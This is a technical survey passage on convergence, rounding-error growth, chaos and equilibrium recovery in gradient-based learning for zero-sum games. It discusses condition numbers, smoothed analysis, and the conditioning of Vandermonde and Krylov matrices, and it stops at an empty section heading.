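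### Small games can be harder than large ones

Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, give a hard game with only three actions per player. Its payoff matrix is diagonal, with entries γ, 2γ and 1, where γ is tiny. Both players' equilibrium probabilities are proportional to (2, 1, 2γ). If the x-player always chooses its first action and the y-player always chooses its third, the duality gap is only γ, even though the y-player's strategy is at a distance of about 1.25 from equilibrium.

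They measure this difficulty by the largest number ω for which

duality gap ≥ ω × distance from equilibrium

at every pair of strategies. Existing proofs of exponential convergence for optimistic GDA and extragradient give step counts that grow as a polynomial in 1/ω. In the example ω is at most 2γ. It takes only about L bits to write down γ = 2⁻ᴸ, so the step count in these guarantees can be exponential in the length of the game's description.

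Small changes to the payoffs of such a game can greatly lower its condition number. If γ is a billionth, the payoff condition number is a billion, but adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every payoff typically raises the smallest singular value to about 0.005 and lowers the condition number to about 200.

Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming works well in practice despite exponentially bad worst cases. An adversary chooses the input, nature adds a little random noise, and the analysis asks how the algorithm performs on the result. Anagnostides and Sandholm let the adversary choose any payoffs between −1 and 1, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each. They prove that, with high probability, the number of steps needed to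 bring the duality gap below ε is at most

(a polynomial in k and 1/s) × log(1/ε).

The result covers optimistic GDA, extragradient and an iterated version of Nesterov's smoothing technique, which solves a series of smoothed approximations to the game. For optimistic multiplicative weights, the new bound improves on earlier ones but is still not polynomial. The existing worst-case analysis of that rule gives an exponential bound even in well-behaved games, so it isn't clear whether the rule itself is slower.

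For unconstrained games, the result follows from known bounds on the condition number of a noisy matrix. Probabilities make the proof harder because the noise also determines which actions the equilibrium uses, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Anagnostides and Sandholm show that ω can't be tiny unless at least one of three things is:

- the smallest positive equilibrium probability
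- the smallest payoff loss from switching to an action the equilibrium doesn't use
- the distance from some column of the reduced payoff matrix, restricted to the actions in use, to the span of the others.

They then treat the equilibrium as one of the random variables and show that each of these quantities is unlikely to be close to zero.

The polynomial is too large to predict running times. Chaining the published inequalities gives a lower bound on ω that falls faster than k⁻¹⁰, and Anagnostides and Sandholm say they made no effort to optimise it. Their model also requires independent noise on every payoff, which excludes games such as poker, where one rule fixes many payoffs at once. They leave open how to handle such dependencies. Without noise, they show that the step count is polynomial in k and 1/δ if every change to the matrix of norm at most δ leaves the equilibrium non-degenerate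 and the same actions in use.

*High-Probability Polynomial-Time Complexity of Restarted PDHG for Linear Programming* (Xiong, 2025) bounds the number of steps needed for a related problem, random linear programs whose constraint matrix has independent entries. The method, restarted primal–dual hybrid gradient, is included in several commercial linear-programming solvers. It alternates the players' updates, adds a look-ahead and periodically restarts from the average. Suppose the numbers of variables and constraints, and the difference between them, are all proportional to k. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method finds which variables are positive within about k³/δ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and needs on the order of (k/δ)·log(1/ε) more steps to come within ε of the solution. The factor k/δ also appears in the distribution of κ for a random k × k matrix, where κ exceeds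 k/δ with probability of order δ.

The first stage is harder when the positive components of the optimal solutions are uneven. Xiong proves another bound for this stage, proportional to the ratio of the average positive component to the smallest. These results don't replace the smoothed analysis, because they concern fully random programs rather than small changes to arbitrary games. The method's worst-case bounds can still be exponentially large.

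### What rescaling and preconditioning can repair

Dividing every payoff by √k keeps ‖A‖ near 1.15 in the uniform random games, so one step size works at every k. But it also divides the smallest singular value by √k, which leaves κ unchanged, so the rescaled game converges no faster than the original when each uses its best step size.

Multiplying only one player's payoffs by a factor l also leaves the equilibrium unchanged. De Montbrun and Renault show that in optimistic GDA this has the same effect on convergence as multiplying η by √l. They suggest this rescaling as a way to use the same η across several games.

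When strategies are probabilities, subtracting a constant from every payoff can help more. This shifts every entry of a player's gradient by the same amount, and the projection onto the simplex removes the shift. For payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with k = 500, ‖A‖ is about 250, which suggests a step-size limit of 0.008 for alternating updates. After subtracting ½ from every payoff, ‖A‖ is about 13, and the limit near an equilibrium that uses every action is about 0.15. If strategies were unconstrained, the same subtraction would change the game.

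Players can reduce κ only by treating some directions differently from others, most simply by giving each strategy its own step size. In an unconstrained game, this reduces κ to 1 in the diagonal example with entries γ, 2γ and 1, where each coordinate has its own plane. It helps little with a large random matrix, because the rows and columns already have nearly equal lengths and the small singular values come from combinations of many strategies that nearly cancel.

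Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a whole matrix. De Montbrun and Renault let one player keep its gradient Ay + b while the other follows A⁻¹x instead of Aᵀx, with a suitable linear term. One player's response is then proportional to σ and the other's to 1/σ, so the effective step is η in every plane. For a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, this improves the best factor per step from 0.956 to 0.707, so a tenfold reduction takes about seven steps instead of 51. The factor 0.707 can be achieved for every nonzero A, using a generalised inverse if A is not invertible.

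As with the implicit rules, anyone who can compute the exact inverse can also solve a single game directly. An approximate inverse would take less computation, but using one carelessly can make the players diverge. De Montbrun and Renault note that optimistic GDA is unstable at all sufficiently small steps if the product of the two players' matrices has an eigenvalue with the wrong sign or an imaginary part, and an approximation to A⁻¹ can introduce such an eigenvalue.

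The y-player can more safely multiply its own gradient, Aᵀx + c, by a positive-definite matrix P that approximates (AᵀA)⁻¹. This amounts to changing the units and directions in which the y-player measures its strategy, so the eigenvalues keep the right sign and the equilibrium doesn't move. Setting P = (AᵀA)⁻¹ turns Aᵀx into A⁻¹x. But the y-player can't work out P from its own gradient alone. If the strategies are probabilities, P would also have to suit the actions used at equilibrium, which the players don't know at the start.

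## How fast do small errors grow during play?

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits, so computers store most numbers inexactly and round the result of every operation to fit. *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) uses the standard model, in which the computed result is the exact one times 1 + δ, where the size of δ is at most the format's unit roundoff, u. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, u is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

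Shorter number formats are faster but much less precise. By Carson's figures, an NVIDIA H100 processor can do about 59 times as many 8-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones, but the unit roundoff u for 8-bit formats is 0.06 or more. The 4-bit formats described in *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) store only one fraction bit, so rounding can change a number by as much as 20%.

### Rounding errors and step errors

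Simultaneous GDA spirals outward because its steps are finite, and would do so even in exact arithmetic. Numerical analysts call the error from finite steps truncation error, and Earn, in *Symplectic Integration without Roundoff Error*, describes it as an unavoidable consequence of a finite time step. For σ = 1 and η = 0.1, each step makes the players' distance from equilibrium about 0.5% too large. That error is about 45 trillion times u in double precision, so computing with more digits would make no visible difference.

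Rounding can matter more than the error from the step itself when steps are small and the number format has low precision. The error from one step, about ½η²σ², equals the unit roundoff u when ησ = √(2u), which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in double precision but 0.09 in bf16, a 16-bit format. Very small steps can stop the strategies from changing. The nearest bf16 numbers to 1 are about 0.004 below it and 0.008 above it, so a strategy at 1 rounds back to 1 after an update of 0.001.

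Compensated summation reduces rounding error with little extra computation by storing each strategy as a pair of numbers, so that the part lost to rounding carries over to the next update. According to *Tuning symplectic integrators is easy and worthwhile* (2021), the error falls by a factor equal to the size of the update divided by the size of the stored value.

### A disturbance follows the update matrix

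Suppose two runs of the same game start at w and w + e, where w lists both players' strategies and e is a small disturbance. In the unconstrained game, one round multiplies each run's distance vector from the equilibrium w∗ by the update matrix M. The difference between the runs is then

e′ = M(w + e − w∗) − M(w − w∗) = Me.

So the disturbance grows or shrinks exactly as the distance from equilibrium would, wherever the players are. After t rounds it is Mᵗe.

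For σ = 1, simultaneous GDA with η = 0.1 multiplies a disturbance by √1.01 per step, so growth by a factor of 10¹⁶ takes 16 ln(10)/(½ ln 1.01), or about 7,400 steps. Alternating GDA with η = 2.1, just above its limit, multiplies the disturbance by about 1.88 per step, so the same growth takes only about 60 steps. The table shows how long one rounding error of size u takes to reach size 1.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | Simultaneous GDA, η = 0.1 | Alternating GDA, η = 2.1 |
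|---|---|---|---|
| Double (64-bit) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7,400 steps | 58 steps |
| Single (32-bit) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 | 26 |
| fp16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 | 12 |
| bf16 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1,100 | 9 |
| fp8 (e4m3) | 6 × 10⁻² | 560 | 4 |

Below its limit, alternating GDA keeps a disturbance on an ellipse, just as it does the strategies. The ratio of the ellipse's axes bounds the growth, so a single disturbance can never grow by more than

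√((2 + η‖A‖)/(2 − η‖A‖)).

This factor is 1.05 at η‖A‖ = 0.1, 1.7 at 1 and 20 at 1.99.

Each round also adds new rounding errors. If these errors all had the same direction, their total would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows like the square root of that number. After a million rounds in double precision, the total would be roughly 10⁻¹⁰ in the first case and 10⁻¹³ in the second.

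Astronomers face the same problem when they simulate planetary orbits with symplectic methods, the family that includes alternating GDA. *WHFast* (2015) explains that energy errors follow the square-root rule, known as Brouwer's law, if the arithmetic is unbiased, but grow linearly if it is biased. Position errors can grow faster. According to *Fidelity and Reversibility in the Restricted Three Body Problem* (2014), they grow like the square root of the number of steps n when every orbit takes the same time, but like n^(3/2) when the time depends on the orbit's width. In the second case, a small error in the width also changes the players' speed. In the unconstrained game, all laps in any one plane take the same time, but in matching pennies under alternating multiplicative weights, wider laps take longer, so one would expect position errors to grow like n^(3/2).

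Learning rules that converge shrink old errors while each step adds new ones. If the strategies have entries of order 1, extragradient at its best step size keeps independent errors in the plane that converges most slowly at around κu, where κ is the payoff condition number and u is the unit roundoff. In a typical random game with 500 strategies, κ is about 1,800, so the error settles near 2 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision and 10⁻⁴ in single precision. In bf16 it would be about 7, which is larger than the strategies.

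The gradient also becomes less accurate as the number of strategies k grows, because each entry of Ay is a sum of k products. Worst-case bounds on the sum's rounding error grow like ku. Carson notes that such bounds often require ku < 1, but probabilistic analysis can replace k with √k. At k = 500, ku is about 0.25 in fp16 and 2 in bf16, while √k·u is about 0.01 in fp16 and 0.09 in bf16.

### When large errors are harmless

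After 7,400 steps of simultaneous GDA, an error of 1 is small relative to the strategies, because players who started at distance one from equilibrium are by then 10¹⁶ away. In a single plane, the strategies and an existing error grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. New rounding errors are proportional to the current strategies and raise the relative error by about u per step. The computed spiral is therefore still accurate to about 12 significant digits.

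The relative error can grow much faster when the game has several planes. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it has one plane with σ = 1 and another with σ = 3. If the players start in the first plane and a disturbance 10⁻¹⁶ times as large enters the second, then at η = 0.1 the disturbance becomes as large as the component in the first plane after about 970 steps. The relative error is then 100%, although the players are only about 120 times as far from equilibrium as when they started.

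Even a small relative error can hide information about the equilibrium. Double-precision numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so once the strategies are that large, the stored values are too coarse to distinguish an equilibrium strategy of 0.3 from one of 0.7. The strategies also eventually overflow. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, strategies that start at distance one from the equilibrium exceed the largest fp16 number after about 2,200 steps and the largest double-precision number after about 143,000.

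### How dimension enters through volume

The earlier area argument for the game xy extends to games with more strategies. Each round of simultaneous GDA multiplies the volume of a small region of starting points by the determinant of M, which is

(1 + η²σ₁²)(1 + η²σ₂²) … (1 + η²σₖ²).

For small steps, the logarithm of this product is about η² times the sum of the squared singular values of A, which equals the sum of its squared entries. With payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, that sum is about k²/3. The log-volume therefore grows by about η²k²/3 per round, and doubling the number of strategies quadruples this rate.

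This increase is partly due to the larger number of directions in which the region can expand. The players' joint strategy has 2k coordinates, so the average logarithmic growth per direction is about η²k/6. If the players shrink the step in proportion to 1/√k, to allow for the larger ‖A‖, the log-volume grows at a rate proportional to k and the growth per direction does not depend on k.

| Step size | Strategies k | Volume growth per round | Average growth per direction |
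|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 3,600-fold | 0.8% |
| 1/‖A‖ | 20 | 60-fold | 11% |
| 1/‖A‖ | 500 | About 10⁴⁴-fold | 11% |

Alternating GDA preserves volume at every step size, including unstable ones. Volume growth therefore reveals one source of instability but can miss others.

### Chaos under multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights isn't linear, so its disturbances grow at different rates in different places. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, analysed it in terms of each action's cumulative payoff. They proved that one round multiplies the volume of a tiny region by

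1 + Cη² + terms of order η⁴ and above,

where C is the variance of Aᵢⱼ − (Ay)ᵢ − (Aᵀx)ⱼ when the players draw actions i and j from their current strategies. C measures how much the payoff depends on the combination of actions. It is zero only in trivial games, where the payoff is a sum of one term for each player's action.

In matching pennies, C = 16p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads. C is 1 at the equilibrium and about 0.0016 when both players show heads 1% of the time, so the expansion nearly stops near a corner.

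The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth per round of the logarithm of a tiny disturbance:

limit of (1/t) ln(‖eₜ‖/‖e₀‖) as t → ∞.

For simultaneous GDA, the largest Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln(1 + η²‖A‖²). This is positive even though the spiral is regular, which is why many definitions of chaos also require the motion to stay bounded. Cheung and Piliouras use a different measure, Lyapunov time, which is how long a tiny disturbance takes to double. If the volume of a region in d dimensions grows by a factor of 1 + β per round, its width must grow by a factor of at least about (1 + β)^(1/d). The Lyapunov time is then at most of order d/β, or 1/η² for a fixed game.

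Their theorem requires every probability to stay above some δ > 0. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the step size η must be at most 1/(32k⁴) and also below a limit that depends on δ and the game. The first limit alone is 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 20 actions and 5 × 10⁻¹³ for 500, though these conditions are sufficient and perhaps far from necessary. Cumulative payoffs change by at most η per round, so the volume can grow only polynomially. The exponential growth therefore can't continue forever, and some starting points must leave the region where every probability is above δ. The theorem doesn't establish a positive Lyapunov exponent over an infinite run.

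*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) attributes the numerical instability of experiments with multiplicative weights to this sensitivity. In matching pennies, at least, rounding errors take a long time to become visible. Near the equilibrium, the log-odds follow simultaneous GDA with σ = 1, so at η = 0.1 a disturbance doubles about every 140 rounds. Players who start 0.01 from equilibrium in log-odds reach distance 1 after about 900 rounds, while a disturbance of 10⁻¹⁶ has grown only to 10⁻¹⁴. Predictions from a starting point known to only two decimal places fail much sooner.

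The 2020 paper also proves that, under mild conditions on the payoffs and for small enough steps, any pair of mixed strategies has starting points arbitrarily close to it from which play reaches a round where each player puts nearly all their probability on one action. In a three-action game where payoffs in the same row or column differ by at least 0.5, the theorem's formula requires a step below 10⁻⁸⁴ for both players to reach 99%. In double precision, adding a step that small to a cumulative payoff of 1 would leave the total unchanged.

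In coordination games the sign of C flips, so multiplicative weights contracts volume instead. The optimistic version contracts volume in zero-sum games and expands it in coordination games. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extends the chaos results to broader families of games. But Cheung and Piliouras warn that volume is an imperfect measure. They give examples where it shrinks without bringing stability, and others where it grows near the boundary while the probabilities barely change.

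### What an observer can predict

Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, consider an observer who knows the game and the learning rule but has only a probability distribution over the players' current state. One measure of this uncertainty is differential entropy, which changes each round by the average logarithm of the volume growth. Feng and colleagues prove that this entropy rises at least linearly under simultaneous multiplicative weights with small steps, but stays constant under alternating multiplicative weights at any step size.

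Constant entropy doesn't make alternating play easy to predict. In one simulation of rock-paper-scissors, 400 starting points from a small square spread across the simplex, and the variance of one action's probability rose 400-fold. Feng and colleagues therefore track covariances, which, unlike entropy, reflect this stretching. For unconstrained GDA, they obtain the following growth.

| Form of play | Covariance of current strategies | Covariance of cumulative strategies |
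|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Grows like (1 + η²‖A‖²)ᵗ | Grows at the same rate |
| Continuous, or alternating with small steps | Stays bounded | Stays bounded if A is invertible; otherwise can grow like t² |

The exponent in their theorem is printed as 2t but should be t, because the proof takes 1 + η²‖A‖² as the modulus of an eigenvalue when it is the modulus squared. With ‖A‖ = 1 and η = 0.1, the correct rate doubles the variance about every 70 rounds. The t² growth comes from zero singular values. The players never move in the corresponding planes, so the observer's initial error is added to the cumulative strategy again in every round. After t rounds the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large.

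For other learning rules in the follow-the-regularised-leader family, Feng and colleagues prove an inequality that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Let ΔX be the standard deviation of the total weight a player has put on one action, and Δy that of the action's cumulative payoff. In continuous time,

ΔX · Δy ≥ w/(√2 π),

where w measures the initial uncertainty. It is the cross-sectional area of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid of likely starting states, after any linear change of coordinates that preserves the Hamiltonian structure. The proof rests on Mikhail Gromov's non-squeezing theorem, which says that Hamiltonian motion can't push a ball into a narrower cylinder around a position and its matching momentum, even though it can deform the ball in other ways.

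Unlike Heisenberg's principle, this result sets no minimum uncertainty. An observer who knows the starting state exactly has w = 0 and can predict everything. The proof also assumes that the initial deviations are small enough and that the motion's higher derivatives with respect to the starting state stay bounded. If nearby paths keep separating, those derivatives can grow with time, so a longer forecast may require knowing the starting state more precisely.

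In simulations of alternating multiplicative weights, ΔX tended to peak when Δy was lowest. The two players' probabilities showed a similar trade-off in games with fewer than about ten actions, but the pattern could disappear in larger ones.

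## Why does computing the equilibrium from a few moves fail in larger games?

In alternating GDA with short steps, the players' strategies orbit the equilibrium, and their average takes many rounds to approximate it accurately. A few points should be enough to find the equilibrium, since three points on a circle determine its centre. Kim and Bailey used this idea to compute the equilibrium from 2k rounds of play in a game with k strategies per player. In exact arithmetic, their method works at any step size, except in degenerate games such as the one with the identity matrix. In double precision, the results from a single run stop being useful at about k = 5.

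### One equation per round

Let gₜ = Ayₜ + b be the x-player's gradient and hₜ = Aᵀxₜ + c the y-player's. An observer sees both players' strategies and the x-player's gradient, but doesn't know A, b or c. Because Ay∗ + b = 0, the gradient gₜ equals A(yₜ − y∗), and the quantity that alternating GDA conserves becomes

‖xₜ − x∗‖²/η₁ + ‖yₜ − y∗‖²/η₂ − (xₜ − x∗)·gₜ.

The only unknowns here are x∗ and y∗. Expanding the squares produces the terms ‖x∗‖² and ‖y∗‖², but these are the same in every round and cancel when the observer subtracts one round from the next. After substituting the update rules, what remains is

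(gₜ + gₜ₊₁)·(xₜ₊₁ − x∗) = hₜ₊₁·(yₜ + yₜ₊₁ − 2y∗).

The observer can compute hₜ₊₁ = (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)/η₂ from the y-player's move. Each round therefore gives one linear equation in the 2k unknown entries of x∗ and y∗, and 2k independent equations determine them all.

Take the game f = xy − 2x − 3y, with one number per player and an equilibrium at (3, 2). With η = ½, players who start at (5, 2) move to (5, 3) and then to (4.5, 3.75). The x-player's gradients at these points are 0, 1 and 1.75, and the y-player's moves of 1 and 0.75 show that its gradients were 2 and 1.5. The two equations are

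1·(5 − x∗) = 2·(5 − 2y∗)

2.75·(4.5 − x∗) = 1.5·(6.75 − 2y∗).

Their solution is x∗ = 3 and y∗ = 2. The average of the three recorded pairs is (4.83, 2.92), which is still far from that solution.

The equation holds at every step size for a simple reason. For any pair of strategies, the products (x − x∗)·g and h·(y − y∗) are both equal to (x − x∗)·A(y − y∗), so

g·x∗ − h·y∗ = g·x − h·y.

Kim and Bailey's equation is the sum of this identity at (xₜ₊₁, yₜ) and at (xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁). They found it through the conserved quantity, but it needs only a bilinear payoff and an equilibrium where both gradients are zero. When strategies are probabilities, the conserved quantity can change when play reaches the boundary, and an observer can no longer work out the gradient from a move that ends in a projection. But an observer who records the gradients themselves can still use the identity if the equilibrium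 uses every action or the observer knows which actions it uses.

Kim and Bailey also give two versions in which the x-player learns less about its opponent. If it sees only the length of the opponent's strategy vector, it can recover x∗ and b after 2k + 1 rounds. If it sees only the length of the opponent's gradient, it can recover x∗ after k rounds from

(xₜ₊₁ − x∗)·(gₜ₊₁ − gₜ) = η₂‖hₜ₊₁‖².

### Results from a single run

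Kim and Bailey tested the method on 30 random games for each k from 1 to 20, drawing all payoffs and linear terms uniformly between −1 and 1. They used short steps of at most 1/k, then repeated the runs with steps ten times as long. They also tested coordination games with short steps. The table gives the average relative error in x∗, which is the distance between the computed and true strategies divided by the length of the true one. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1.

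| k | Short steps | Coordination games | Long steps | Recovery condition number, long steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 × 10⁴ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.018 | 9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 44 | 268 | 5.4 × 10⁵⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 20 | 143 | 9,350 | 1.6 × 10¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁷ |

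With short steps, the method loses about four or five digits of accuracy for each added strategy until none are left. Long steps give far larger errors from k = 3 onwards. These errors are averages, so a few games with large errors can dominate them. In coordination games, for example, the average error is 0.018 at k = 3 but 0.0002 at k = 4.

The version that uses the length of the opponent's gradient stays accurate at slightly larger k because it needs only half as many equations. With short steps, its error is 7 × 10⁻⁵ at k = 5 but 6.3 at k = 7.

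### Why short steps repeat the same equation

Kim and Bailey suspect that short steps make consecutive strategies, and therefore consecutive equations, too similar. They don't calculate how quickly this degrades the computed equilibrium, but the rate follows from their equation.

The coefficients of x∗ and y∗ in each equation depend linearly on the players' distance from equilibrium, which each round multiplies by the update matrix M. If A is invertible, each row of coefficients is therefore a fixed matrix N times the row before it. Starting from a first row r, the rows are

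r, Nr, N²r, …, N²ᵏ⁻¹r.

A matrix built from successive powers in this way is called a Krylov matrix. N has the same eigenvalues as M, and applying it t times multiplies the part of r along each eigenvector by λᵗ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The system therefore factors into a Vandermonde matrix, whose entries are these powers, and a second matrix that depends on the starting strategies and the eigenvectors. If the Vandermonde matrix is badly conditioned, the system generally is too.

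This problem can occur even in the one-number game above. These are the coefficients of x∗ and y∗ in its two equations for three step sizes and the same starting point.

| Step size η | First row | Second row | Recovery condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (0.002, −4) | (0.006, −4) | 2,000 |
| ½ | (1, −4) | (2.75, −3) | 4 |
| 10 | (20, −4) | (−1,940, 396) | 24,500 |

At η = 0.001 the two equations describe almost the same line. At η = 10 the second row is about 100 times as long as the first and points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Only the middle step size gives two clearly different equations.

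Short steps increase the condition number much more when there are more strategies. Let a = √(η₁η₂)‖A‖ be the effective step in the fastest plane. When a is small, every eigenvalue lies within about a of 1, so consecutive rows differ by a fraction of about a, the differences between those differences are of order a², and so on. The part of the last of the 2k rows that is independent of the earlier rows has a relative size of only about a²ᵏ⁻¹. Halving both steps halves a, which multiplies the condition number by about 2²ᵏ⁻¹. This factor is 32 at k = 3 and about 550 billion at k = 20.

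Shah and Urschel (2026), in *On the exponential rate of the condition number of Fourier submatrices*, make this kind of estimate precise. Below the step limit, the eigenvalues of alternating GDA are points on the unit circle at angles of ±2 arcsin(ησ/2), so short steps crowd them into an arc around 1. If 2k points are evenly spaced along a short arc of length L, Shah and Urschel's formula gives a condition number of roughly

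(4e/L)²ᵏ⁻¹,

apart from factors that grow only like a power of k. Suppose both players use a step of 1/(2k), in the middle of Kim and Bailey's short range. In a typical random game, L is then about 1.15/√k. The eigenvalues aren't exactly evenly spaced, but the formula gives the right scale.

| k | Arc length L, in degrees | Estimated condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 30 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
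| 6 | 27 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 21 | 10²⁸ |
| 20 | 15 | 2 × 10⁶³ |

Double precision has about 16 digits, so the computation should stop working for a typical game between k = 6 and k = 7. The average error becomes large slightly earlier because some games have very small step sizes. At k = 5, cutting both step sizes to a tenth multiplies the condition number by about a billion.

Longer steps spread the eigenvalues out, but not evenly enough. *How Bad Are Vandermonde Matrices?* (Pan, 2015) shows that a large Vandermonde matrix is badly conditioned unless its points are roughly evenly spaced on or near the unit circle. Exactly even spacing gives a condition number of one. But if one half of the circle holds 32 evenly spaced points and the other half only 16, the condition number exceeds a million.

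In a large random game at the longest stable step, η‖A‖ = 2, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the eigenvalues a density proportional to 1 + cos θ at angle θ. They cover the whole circle but are still sparse near −1. For this density, Shah and Urschel's more general theorem gives a condition number that grows like e²ᵏ. This is much smaller than with short steps, but it is still about 10¹⁷ at k = 20. In double precision, no stable step size would let a single run recover the equilibrium of a typical game much larger than that.

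### Why long steps are worse

Above the limit for alternating GDA, at least one eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle, and its powers grow exponentially. Pan proves that if the largest eigenvalue has modulus s > 1, an n by n Vandermonde matrix has a condition number of at least

sⁿ⁻¹/√n.

With k = 20, n is 40. At η‖A‖ = 2.1, s is about 1.88 and the bound is 7 × 10⁹. At η‖A‖ = 5, s is about 23 and the bound is 2 × 10⁵². Dividing each equation by its largest coefficient would make the rows equally long, but they would still line up with the fastest-growing direction.

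The reported error at k = 20 is 10¹²⁸, even larger than this condition number would suggest. Multiplying 1.7 × 10⁶⁷ by the unit roundoff of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ gives only about 10⁵¹. Much of the difference comes from rounding error in the known side of each equation. If the strategies have grown to size S, computing that side involves subtracting nearly equal products of size S² to get a number of size S, which multiplies the relative rounding error by a further factor of about S. If S is also around 10⁶⁷, the predicted error becomes about 10¹¹⁸.

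The stated step sizes don't seem large enough to produce such growth, though. At k = 20, steps ten times the short ones would be at most 0.5, and ‖A‖ is typically about 5.2. With these values, the strategies could grow by a factor of at most about 10²⁶ over 40 rounds, and most games would stay below the stability limit. The reported errors look more like the result of steps that didn't shrink as k increased.

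The printed range for short steps, −1/k to 1/k, is also odd. Taken literally, it would give about half the games one positive and one negative step. The players in those games would move apart as they do in a coordination game, even though Kim and Bailey chose the range to keep play bounded. The recovery equation still holds for steps of either sign.

### Coordination games

In a coordination game, subtracting one round's conserved quantity from the next round's gives a similar linear equation with some signs reversed. But the eigenvalues are now positive real numbers, so no step size can spread them around a circle.

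For a K by K Vandermonde matrix with positive real points, *Vandermonde Matrices with Nodes in the Unit Disk and the Large Sieve* (2017) quotes a lower bound by Bernhard Beckermann. The condition number is at least about

(1 + √2)²ᴷ/(2(K + 1)),

whatever the points are. With k = 20 and K = 40, this is 5 × 10²⁸. A zero-sum game could in principle have singular values that place its eigenvalues evenly around the circle, but a coordination game can't.

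A lucky starting point doesn't prevent the exponential growth either. If both players use the same step size, the update matrix in a coordination game is symmetric. *The condition number of real Vandermonde, Krylov and positive definite Hankel matrices* (Beckermann, 2000) proves exponential lower bounds on the condition number of Krylov matrices built from any symmetric matrix. *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure* (2016) shows that their singular values fall at least geometrically, so after a certain point more rounds add almost no new information.

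### Least squares and regularisation

Kim and Bailey tried two standard remedies for a badly conditioned system. Least squares looks for the strategies that violate the equations least in total. Tikhonov regularisation, also known as ridge regression, replaces the system Kz = q with

(KᵀK + λI)z = Kᵀq,

where λ is a positive number that keeps the matrix on the left away from singularity. These are the average errors with short steps from a single start.

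| k | Direct solution | Least squares | Tikhonov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.81 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 44 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 143 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An error of 0.92 is barely better than guessing zero, though Kim and Bailey describe the remaining errors as small and say both remedies perform well with short steps. In the five larger games they tried, with k from 100 to 500, the least-squares error in x∗ was between 0.996 and 1.00.

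The two remedies produce errors near one because they shrink the answer. Tikhonov regularisation multiplies the part of the solution that belongs to a singular value s of K by s²/(s² + λ), so that part nearly vanishes when s² is much smaller than λ. At k = 2 the direct solution was accurate to about nine digits, and regularising made it much less accurate. Least squares should give the same answer as the direct method when a square system has a unique solution. It probably differs here because standard software treats very small singular values as zero and returns the shortest remaining solution.

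Neither remedy makes the computation accurate when the steps are long. At k = 20, the average error is still 3 × 10¹¹⁷ with least squares and 5 × 10⁹⁰ with Tikhonov regularisation.

Numerical analysts have met this difficulty before. *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations* (2025) reviews minimal polynomial extrapolation and reduced rank extrapolation, two older methods that compute the fixed point of a linear iteration from a finite number of iterates. Alternating GDA is such an iteration, and the equilibrium is its fixed point. In the one-number game above with η = ½, the equilibrium is exactly

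4w₀ − 7w₁ + 4w₂,

where w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the three recorded pairs. When A is the identity matrix, the same three weights work for any number of strategies, because every plane moves in the same way. Extrapolation therefore succeeds in a game where Kim and Bailey's system has no unique solution.

In most games, extrapolation also needs more rounds as k grows, and it has the same numerical problem. The differences between successive iterates form a Krylov matrix, which *Acceleration Methods* (2021) calls "notoriously poorly conditioned". *Regularized Nonlinear Acceleration* (2016) reports that even with about five iterates, the resulting system is usually singular or nearly so. It also uses Tikhonov regularisation, but applies it to the weights given to the iterates instead of to the solution itself. As λ grows, these weights become equal and the answer approaches the plain average of the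 iterates. When players use alternating GDA with a stable step, this average converges to the equilibrium, so it would be a much better fallback than zero.

*GDA-AM* (2021) avoids solving for high powers of the update matrix directly by applying Anderson mixing, which combines recent iterates, to minimax problems. On linear problems, Anderson mixing with restarts is equivalent to restarted GMRES, a standard solver that searches combinations of Krylov vectors for the best answer. GMRES makes each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so nearly parallel vectors don't accumulate. It also needs new gradients as it runs, whereas Kim and Bailey's observer needs only a record of past play.

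### One move from each of many starts

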